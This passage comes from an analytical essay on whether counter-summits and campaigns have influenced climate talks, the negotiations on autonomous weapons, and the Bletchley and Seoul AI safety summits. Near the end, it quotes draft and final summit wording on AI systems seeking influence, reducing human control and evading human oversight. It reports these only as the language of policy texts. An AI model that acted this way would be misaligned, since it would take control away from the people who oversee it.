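| Defend the rights of Mother Earth | In brackets | Absent |
| Respect human rights in all climate action | In brackets, with "shall" | Present, with "should" |

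The proposals survived another round of talks in Tianjin in October, where Bolivia reported attempts to replace the draft with a shorter one containing only points of likely consensus. This is roughly what happened at the next COP, in Cancún. On 9 December Solón complained that the real drafting had moved into informal meetings, and Bolivia submitted three proposals to bring it back, as Third World Network (2010) reported. The following afternoon the Mexican presidency issued a text without brackets or options and gave delegates about three hours to read it. Raman (2010), in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, describes the offer as "take it or leave it".

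Bolivia refused, and under the consensus rule that should have stopped the decision. But governments had never agreed on formal rules of procedure for the climate talks, so nobody had settled what consensus meant. Solón argued that it meant no state explicitly objected. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who chaired the conference, answered that consensus did not give one state a veto. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011) shows that she promised to note Bolivia's position and then declared the decision adopted.

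One state could get the Cochabamba proposals into the draft because the draft collected everyone's positions. The proposals could stay there only if other governments defended them when the chair cut the text down, and few did. Cuba and Ecuador criticised parts of the final text, and Nicaragua asked for more time to hear all sides, but none of them joined Bolivia in blocking it. Raman, who was sympathetic to Bolivia, reports that many developing countries had concerns but feared that a second failure after Copenhagen would wreck the UN process. Bolivia was easy to overrule in Cancún because it objected alone, whereas seven objectors had blocked the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord.

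Of the proposals, only the human rights clause clearly reached the final decision. In August, Solón had listed it among Bolivia's gains. But the UN Human Rights Council had already linked human rights to climate change in 2009, after lobbying by the Maldives, and human rights lawyers had pressed negotiators for similar language. The name Mother Earth reappeared in the preamble to the 2015 Paris Agreement, but governments attributed it to "some cultures" and granted Mother Earth no rights.

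The Cochabamba conference also probably did not originate these demands. In Copenhagen four months earlier, Morales had called for a 1 °C limit, payment of climate debt and a climate court. Bolivia would probably have proposed most of them in 2010 without the conference. The conference gave it detailed proposals and let its diplomats claim to speak for popular movements as well as a small state, but neither advantage persuaded other governments.

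### The 1.5 °C goal and the loss and damage fund

Two other demands that once seemed as hopeless did enter climate agreements, after groups of vulnerable states had adopted each one and raised it repeatedly for years.

The Alliance of Small Island States wanted to limit warming to 1.5 °C because some of its members might not survive greater warming. By the end of the Copenhagen conference, 112 countries supported that limit or the related target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Leaders kept 2 °C in the Accord but agreed to consider 1.5 °C in a review, and governments repeated the promise in Cancún. This kept the goal on the agenda until 2015. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition that included the EU and eventually the United States. Governments then agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

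Outside campaigners had a part in this. The American group 350.org coordinated more than 5,000 events in 181 countries on a single day in October 2009, and McGregor credits it and its allies with winning over the 112 governments. Its founder, Bill McKibben, said they were not the right 112, since none of the largest emitters was among them. Rietig is more sceptical and thinks campaigners and developing countries made similar demands because both relied on the same UN scientific reports. The islands also had specialist help inside the talks from lawyers at FIELD, a London charity, and scientists at Climate Analytics, a German institute. These advisers could supply calculations and draft clauses that small ministries lacked the staff to produce, and they had little need to persuade the islands' governments.

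Loss and damage is the UN's term for harm from climate change that countries cannot prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of land to the sea. In 1991, on behalf of the small islands, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool to cover it. Rich countries resisted for three decades, largely because they feared legal liability. In 2013 governments created a body to study the problem, and in 2022, at the COP in Egypt, they agreed to set up a fund after the EU dropped its opposition. Developing countries had negotiated as one bloc, with NGOs lobbying in support.

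Klimaforum09 had also asked for a fund for climate victims, thirteen years before governments agreed to one. This is poor evidence that the forum influenced them, since Vanuatu had made its proposal eighteen years before Klimaforum09. The signatories in Copenhagen also wanted payments to be mandatory and international financial institutions to have no role, but contributions to the actual fund are voluntary and the World Bank hosts it.

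### The People's Summit in Belém

Brazil hosted COP30 in the Amazonian city of Belém in November 2025. Social movements spent more than two years preparing a People's Summit alongside it, which ran from 12 to 16 November at the Federal University of Pará. Ayala Ferreira of Brazil's Landless Rural Workers' Movement, one of the organisers, told Agência Brasil (2025) that they wanted to build one of the country's largest working-class uprisings.

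Attendance figures vary widely. Organisers expected 30,000 people and afterwards counted more than 25,000, from over 60 countries. Green Left's *COP30 Peoples' Summit calls for indigenous-led solutions* gives more than 70,000. That number probably comes from the Peoples' Summit (2025) declaration, which applies it to a "process" that included several months of preparation. Green Left also reports that at least 50,000 people marched through Belém on 15 November, and that only 360 of the more than 5,000 Indigenous people there had passes to the negotiating zone. Some protesters had forced their way into the zone on 11 November.

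The declaration had 1,109 signatories, about three times as many as Klimaforum09's. Participants condemned market-based "false solutions" and capitalist production. They called for a just transition and popular participation in climate policy, so that workers and local communities would have a say in the change and not bear its costs. The president of COP30, André Corrêa do Lago, accepted the document in person and pledged to take it to the negotiations, Sinimbú (2025) reported. He said he would present it at the opening of the ministers' meeting the next day, according to InfoAmazonia's *Peoples charter delivered to the COP president after mobilization gathering thousands* (2025). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent the participants a letter expressing "great satisfaction" at addressing them, according to *People's Summit* (2025), a page on COP30's official website.

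No earlier climate counter-summit outside Bolivia had received such a welcome from its host. The previous three COPs were held in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, where governments tightly restrict protest, so Brazil had reason to show that its conference was open. Corrêa do Lago risked little by welcoming the counter-summit, because a COP president cannot adopt anything that other governments oppose.

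The COP30 Presidency's *COP 30 executive report* lists a new agreement on a just transition among the results. The agreement overlaps with the People's Summit's demands, but the summit's declaration is unlikely to have caused it. Governments had been discussing a just transition since 2022, trade unions and the Climate Action Network had lobbied for a new mechanism from within the talks, and developing countries had proposed one before Corrêa do Lago received the declaration. Governments also called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. They left carbon markets in place and did not move towards the different economic system the movements wanted.

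Governments also failed to agree on fossil fuels. More than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from them, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Belém 10-21 November 2025 what COP30 leaves behind*, but the final decision left it out. Colombia and the Netherlands responded by announcing a separate conference on phasing out fossil fuels, in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Like Canada's invitation on land mines, this was a way for willing states to go ahead without the rest. Klimaforum09, like many other groups, had called for a phase-out in 2009. By 2025 a large bloc of governments supported one, but still too few, because the UN talks work by consensus.

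### The movement-building defence

Defenders of counter-summits object to judging them by treaty text. They argue that people attend to meet allies, work out a shared programme and return home better able to campaign, and that negotiators are not the main audience. In The Nation's *Klimaforum09 Opens in Copenhagen* (2009), Klimaforum09 spokesman Niels Faster said the organisers did not think politicians could solve the climate crisis and wanted to create an "open, public space". The declaration's signatories hoped to build a "movement of movements". The Canadian writer Naomi Klein, who spoke in Copenhagen, thought the two weeks had succeeded in making rich countries hear about the lives and cultures at risk in poorer ones.

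The defence is partly fair. Counter-summit participants who reject the premises of the official talks can hardly expect to supply clauses for them, and a movement may affect national elections or energy projects long before it affects a treaty. *Transnational actors in environmental politics* notes that almost no research had examined how NGOs and business groups influence climate negotiations that last many years.

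The organisers wanted to influence the negotiations as well as build a movement. In an early Danish plan for the Copenhagen event, Civilsamfundet Klimaforum, they committed to conveying civil society's demands to the negotiating parties as well as the public. Participants in Copenhagen addressed a list of demands to COP15, Bolivia spent most of 2010 trying to get the Cochabamba proposals into a UN agreement, and the Belém organisers handed their declaration to the COP president. It is reasonable to judge the organisers by the results of these efforts, whatever else they achieved.

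There is also little evidence that counter-summits build movements. The same language about climate debt and false solutions recurs from Copenhagen to Belém, which suggests that the movements have kept a common programme for sixteen years. The growth in signatories also suggests movement-building, although signing takes little effort and Brazil has unusually large social movements. Rietig, however, found that public interest fell sharply in the year after Copenhagen, which she blames partly on the unrealistic hopes that campaigners had raised. Better evidence would be a campaign that activists can trace to contacts made at a counter-summit, and that stopped a coal mine or changed a national law.

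## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. For example, a drone is autonomous if it patrols an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank, but not if a pilot steers it onto the tank. The working definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, has sought a treaty on such weapons since 2013, which makes it the longest-running outside campaign about an AI technology. Governments held their first, informal talks about a year after the campaign began, but they still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

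### How the cause found sponsors

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, began warning about autonomous weapons in 2007, and two years later he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The large human rights and disarmament groups took little notice. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, was then studying how such groups choose their causes, and she used robot weapons as one example of a neglected cause.

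Carpenter argues in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats watch which problems these organisations take up and tend to follow. The gatekeepers consider how serious a problem is, but also whether it fits their existing work, who is promoting it and whether a campaign could succeed. For weapons, the most important gatekeepers were Human Rights Watch and the ICRC.

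Autonomous weapons sounded like science fiction and had no victims who could testify. The lack of victims cannot fully explain the neglect, because both organisations had supported a ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted in 1995, before armies had put the lasers into service. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in April 2013 it and other NGOs launched the campaign in London. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the land mine campaign, was among the founders.

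This sequence fits Carpenter's theory well. But American drone strikes had also become controversial by 2012, which would have made the subject more attractive to any organisation looking for a new cause.

### From the launch to the guiding principles

The campaigners took their demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the consensus rule had blocked a land mine ban in 1996. In November 2013 CCW members accepted a French proposal for informal talks, which they held in Geneva in May 2014.

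Seven months from launch to decision is fast for arms diplomacy, but the campaign was not the only cause. The Pentagon had published its own policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and Christof Heyns, the UN's independent investigator of unlawful killings, called for national moratoriums in May 2013. Governments would probably have taken up the subject within a few years anyway, but the campaign made them do so sooner. It also presented the subject as a question of whether machines should decide to kill, when military lawyers might otherwise have treated it as a routine matter of weapons testing.

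In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of researchers signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and newspapers around the world reported it. The letter made it harder to dismiss the campaigners as technically naive. Its effect on governments is difficult to trace, because they had already held two rounds of talks, and their decision in December 2016 to create a formal expert group continued those talks.

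The expert group first met in November 2017. Two years later it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which CCW members endorsed. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they are not binding and prohibit nothing that was previously legal. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 members gave the group the more specific task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group could therefore draft clauses while members still disagreed about whether they would become law.

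### The career of a phrase

Article 36, a small British disarmament group that helped to found the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a paper of April 2013. It later divided the idea into four parts:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene
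- accountability for what happens

An officer who approves every target a computer suggests, without knowing how it chose them, would be in control only formally.

Several delegations used the phrase at the first talks in 2014, and the ICRC uses it in official appeals such as *Autonomous weapons* (2026). It meets one of Betsill and Corell's tests, which is whether terms coined by NGOs enter the jargon of a negotiation, and the dates leave little doubt that it came from NGOs. The underlying concern was older, since the Pentagon's 2012 policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats preferred "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon and then leave the rest to the machine.

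The phrase spread partly because it was vague. Governments could endorse it without agreeing on how much control was enough, but its vagueness also made it easy to dilute. The 2019 principles refer only to "human-machine interaction". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), the draft that delegates debated in September 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A year later, the final version used "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that these words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

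### The text of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, spent three years revising a single draft through 30 days of formal meetings, and campaigners had regular opportunities to comment. He consulted observers online in January 2026 (Acheson, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, 2026), and in March the campaign addressed delegates on the wording of individual paragraphs (Stop Killer Robots, *Box V*, 2026).

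The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and delegates discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a speech-recognition transcript of that meeting, so its wording may be inexact, but delegates largely agreed on what the report contained. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that existing law applies to them, requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

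Many governments that wanted a treaty were disappointed. Brazil's delegate complained that the group had removed requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability that had appeared in every earlier version. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of legal reviews for modified weapons. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. The text kept the word "control" but dropped several of the conditions that would have made it demanding, and much of what these governments lost was the substance of meaningful human control as Article 36 had defined it.

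The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the closed negotiations, identified the delegations responsible as those of the United States and Russia. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's article, the two delegations proposed many changes over about 15 hours. Each had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The United States and Russia also got negotiators to remove a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. No cameras or civil society groups were in the room, whereas campaigners had observed the land mine negotiations in Oslo.

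The ICRC's delegate still welcomed the report's affirmation that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, which the ICRC had argued for years. The delegate called the lack of specific guidance "a missed opportunity" but thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee, which votes on resolutions before the full Assembly, backed the first one on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The vote was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries supported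 the latest resolution on 29 October 2026.

These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The earlier resolutions mostly asked for reports and consultations, which a government could accept without committing itself to new law. Three weeks after the 2026 vote, the campaign counted only 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Campaigners also worked with friendly governments before the review conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations. The forum's sponsors included six governments, the ICRC and the institute itself. In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador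 who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a Russian objection over the rights of observers. The objection disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority backed the 2028 plan early in the week. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes what happened next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

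| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with all the operative parts in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
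| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement.

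Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC and the campaign criticised it. Thöni has a point, since members had never before asked the group to produce an actual instrument. But they have not agreed that it will prohibit anything, and any of the CCW's 128 members can still block its adoption.

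### Why the agenda moved and the law did not

The campaign's influence is moderate by Betsill and Corell's indicators. It helped frame the issue and put it on the agenda, and its vocabulary shaped the drafts. It has not changed the position of the states that matter most, and there is no agreement for it to influence. Some phrases in the September report reflect what campaigners wanted, but states could accept them because the report is not binding.

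The consensus rule explains much of the difference between these results. Military powers gave up little by agreeing to talk in 2013, since each could still block any agreement. Carpenter's gatekeepers could decide what other NGOs campaigned on but had no comparable influence over a state with a veto.

Procedure is only part of the explanation, because the veto matters only if a government wants to use it. In September Russia said that additional prohibitions were unnecessary and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies. India supported further discussion but warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies, which came close to openly rejecting the land mine campaign's method. These governments expect autonomy to be valuable on the battlefield. The blinding laser ban passed under the same consensus rule, probably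 because few armies thought they would need the weapon.

In 2013 the campaign had no victims like the amputees and bomb survivors who had made earlier campaigns persuasive, but the absence of victims also meant that few armies had much to give up. That advantage has faded. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although they did not establish whether the drones had chosen and hit people on their own. Both sides in Ukraine have since developed drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot. Campaigners now have real weapons to cite, but they also face governments that want those weapons used in wars that they or their allies are fighting.

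Some alarming military uses of AI also fall outside the definition. The Washington Post reported that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If officers approved each strike, the system was not an autonomous weapon, even if they had only seconds to check. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would not cover this practice, which is why the deleted clause on human review mattered.

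States have also used disputes over definition to delay negotiations. Some air defence guns have been able to fire automatically for decades, so a broad definition would cover weapons many states already own, while a narrow one may cover nothing. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as systems that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started, a feature no army would want. The characterisation agreed in September 2026 removed one excuse for not negotiating. Two months later Russia and the United States still resisted a binding mandate, which suggests that definition had never been the main obstacle.

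### Whether to leave the consensus forum

After the November result, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere." Løvold agrees. Governments could start an independent process, as Canada did for land mines in Ottawa, or ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations in which a two-thirds majority could adopt a text.

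The CCW's record is the campaigners' best argument for negotiating elsewhere. The Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). CCW members did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing explosives after a war. Their annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Outside the CCW, willing states could restore the deleted clauses and add the ban on weapons that target people directly that the ICRC proposed in a working paper (ICRC, 2026).

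Those who want to keep the talks in the CCW argue that a treaty needs the states that make the weapons. Singapore's delegate said in September that an agreement without them would "hardly be considered effective", and South Korea warned that competing sets of rules would weaken one another. Russia also called other forums counterproductive, but it has an obvious interest in keeping the talks where it has a veto. South Africa's warning against moving carries more weight because the country wanted a mandate to negotiate and had helped lead the Ottawa process. Brazil and Germany also preferred the CCW, although Brazil added that a treaty could not be "indefinitely postponed". Any breakaway group would have to win over governments like these, all of which spoke before the November conference failed.

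The earlier bans suggest that leaving the CCW talks would probably produce a treaty, and a stronger one than the CCW can. They give less reason to expect that it would restrain the main military powers. Autonomous drones are cheap, as land mines were, but armies increasingly regard them as essential, and the departures from the Mine Ban Treaty show that members may leave when a hostile neighbour keeps a weapon they have given up. But staying has not restrained those powers either, and each further year of talks gives them time to build forces around the technology. The case for leaving is therefore stronger than it was before November, provided its supporters accept that the first members would mostly be states without such weapons. They would also need a government willing to take the risk that Canada took in 1996.

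## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and its follow-up in Seoul

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 researchers' letter on autonomous weapons, issued a warning about advanced AI in general. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed in writing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

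Two outside movements wanted different things from this summit. Groups worried about catastrophic risk wanted governments to prepare for AI that people might be unable to control, while unions, human rights organisations and digital rights campaigners wanted governments to deal with the harm AI was already doing in hiring, policing and welfare. Many in the second movement thought the talk of extinction was speculative and convenient for companies that would otherwise face regulation.

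### How catastrophic risk reached the programme

The March letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. It also asked governments for a dedicated AI regulator, independent audits and legal liability for harm. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

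Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought the letter had made Britain pay attention. Until then "everyone was asleep at the wheel" there, he said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Tudorache was a critic of British policy, so the remark was partly a complaint, but the timing fits his account, since the British government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April, with an initial £100 million.

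On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he asked them why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but the center did not publish it until 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations. The publicity that followed the extinction statement cannot explain how the subject reached Downing Street, because the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) already listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

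The publicity helped Sunak justify a summit. He announced it in June on a visit to Washington, days after the statement appeared, and soon after told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

Campaigners wrote the two texts, gathered the signatures and chose when to publish. Scientists made the warning credible, because Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had helped invent the methods behind the new models. Company heads offered Sunak early access to unreleased models, which he could not get elsewhere. The same three executives had signed the May statement, which proposed no particular policy, but not the March letter, which asked them to pause. Governments took a similar position at Bletchley, where they issued a warning but did not call for a pause.

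Some of those who had warned about AI also became advisers. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had argued in the Financial Times in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce in June. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined its advisory board, and the government chose the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, as a technical partner. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) criticised Christiano's ties to OpenAI and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with catastrophic risk. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the campaigning journalism group The Citizens, added that DeepMind's founders had invested in the firm of Matt Clifford, a summit organiser. These ties show who had access to the government, but Sunak had discussed existential threats with the companies before he appointed Hogarth or Christiano.

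The government also had its own reasons. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak chose to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and other forums. Critics suspected that Sunak wanted to attract AI companies to a weak economy and find Britain a role after Brexit. Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, some government would probably have called an AI summit even without any open letters, but it is less likely that the host would have made loss of control a main subject.

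### The groups that wanted a different agenda

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions represent 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

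The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that focused on remote dangers and was organised around the companies that built the systems. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* quotes their examples of present harms, which include "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. The signatories asked for the people most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table", and argued that dealing with present risks would also lay the foundations for managing future ones.

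The Citizens held a counter-summit in London the same day, the People's Summit for AI Safety. Its organisers made four demands:

- real competition, to break up monopolies
- regulation that puts privacy and safety first
- aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination
- emergency measures by online platforms against election disinformation

In The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety*, the group's director, Clara Maguire, rejected the idea that companies should report to world leaders on voluntary commitments. Participants also opposed a leaked plan for an international network. One of them, Zamaan Qureshi, compared the proposed network to the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, and said it would let AI companies "grade their own homework".

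On 31 October Connected by Data ran a workshop at the AI and Society Forum, also in London, where participants designed alternative summits. The organisers offered 12 themes from a parliamentary committee, including bias, privacy and existential risk, added a few of their own, and invited participants to suggest more. Freeguard reports in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that participants chose people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth, none of which was on the committee's list. One group wanted a treaty committing governments to democratic regulatory standards. One participant, asked for a lesson in five words, wrote "AI discussions dangerously polarised".

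A few critics attended the Bletchley Park summit. The office of Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, had helped to get civil society leaders invited, according to a source cited in an article carried by ITPro Today. On 1 November, 12 organisations and individuals who attended published a joint communiqué, CDT's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They called on governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to require independent testing by law, establish liability when things go wrong, and give regulators new powers to impose sanctions. They also wanted researchers to be free of industry influence and to study AI systems in everyday use as well as in laboratories. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study present harms, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with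 extreme risks.

The next day Amba Kak, AI Now's director, told leaders and executives that a handful of companies were gaining too much control over data, computing power and talent. She called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She warned that the companies' promise to allow testing would remain fragile until lawmakers made it binding (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

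### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library. Its organisers presented it as a complement to the summit but ran it "completely independently", according to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023). Officials were friendly towards it, and the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, sent speakers from all four to a panel there (DRCF, 2023).

The AI Fringe report's editorial team came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, the academic programme Responsible AI UK, the AI company Faculty and the communications consultancy Milltown Partners. The report lists 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Clifford Chance and Workday alongside Mozilla and the Open Data Institute. Companies with a commercial interest in AI policy clearly took part, but the list does not distinguish partners that gave money from those that supplied speakers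 or rooms, so it does not show who paid for the event. Connected by Data helped produce the report and also helped lead the protest letter, so it was using a fringe event and outside pressure at the same time.

The Fringe also had a citizens' panel. Eleven members of the public attended sessions, questioned experts and made seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI and a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could open after an accident. Connected by Data organised the panel, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge research programmes.

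The organisers wrote in the report's foreword that they were pleased to see some of the Fringe's themes, such as bias, privacy and skills, in the British government's later response on AI regulation. This is weak evidence of influence, because the government had already made fairness one of the principles of its AI white paper in March 2023, seven months before the Fringe.

### How the demands fared in the official texts

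The Bletchley summit produced two main documents. Governments agreed on every word of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Britain alone wrote the account of the discussions, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), so a demand could appear there without any other government accepting it.

The follow-up summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. China, which had supported the Bletchley Declaration, signed neither. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts.

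In the table, "adopted" means that governments or companies promised to do something close to the demand, and "echoed" means that they mentioned the concern without such a promise.

| Demand | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training of the most powerful models | Some participants suggested proof of safety before release | Companies promised to halt if they could not control "intolerable" risks | Pause absent; echoed in a conditional promise |
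| Make extinction risk from AI a global priority | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; a plan of work on frontier risks | "Severe risks", including evasion of human oversight | Adopted, without the word "extinction" |
| Act on existing harms | "Critically important", but outside the plan of work | "Full spectrum of AI risks" | Echoed |
| Give affected communities an equal seat | Civil society among those who "need to work together" | Civil society to help identify risk thresholds | Echoed |
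| Make rules binding | Some participants wanted a legal footing "in due course" | Governments recognised their role in setting frameworks | Echoed |
| Require independent testing | Companies agreed to support it | Governments promised to promote "credible external evaluations" | Adopted, but voluntary |
| Test systems where people use them | Participants discussed it | "Deployment contexts" among possible criteria | Echoed |
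| Provide liability and redress | Accountability only | Governments encouraged developers to "remedy adverse impacts" | Liability absent; redress echoed at Seoul |
| Break up AI monopolies | One sentence on market concentration, by the chair | No mention | Echoed by the chair only |
| Take emergency action on election disinformation | Concern about deceptive content and elections | No mention | Echoed at Bletchley only |
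| Reject an IPCC-style body | Governments backed an international scientific report | Ministers looked forward to its final version | Absent |

Much of the declaration's wording was written before the protests. Bloomberg's reporters saw a draft dated 16 October, two weeks before the open letter, and officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that the draft already referred to "catastrophic" harm, greater transparency by companies and tools for safety testing. An accompanying document proposed the scientific report. Governments and companies substantially met only one of the communiqué signatories' demands, which was for testing, and the companies had first agreed in May to give Britain early access to their models.

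The final declaration includes a paragraph on risks in "domains of daily life" such as housing, employment and justice, and lists issues from human rights to privacy and bias. This passage is the closest to the open letter. The reporters quoted only parts of the October draft, and nothing like this paragraph, so officials may have added it before or after the 16th. If they met their own deadline, it was in place before the letter appeared. Earlier criticism of the agenda could still have influenced it, as could governments that wanted a broader summit. Harris was in London that week urging action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Ministers used the same words in Seoul, which is at least as much evidence of American diplomats' influence as of campaigners'.

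The people most worried about catastrophe also lost some wording between the draft and the final text. The draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Governments replaced this with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is vaguer and attributes no aims to the machines. In four other passages quoted from the draft, they replaced "dangerous" with milder words such as "harmful" and "significant". It is not known which government asked for these changes.

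The best evidence of a critic's influence is the sentence on market concentration in the chair's summary. Kak raised the subject in front of the leaders on 2 November, and Britain published the summary the same day. However, the sentence is not attributed to anyone and appears in a passage about skills and infrastructure, so another participant may have prompted it.

### What changed in Seoul

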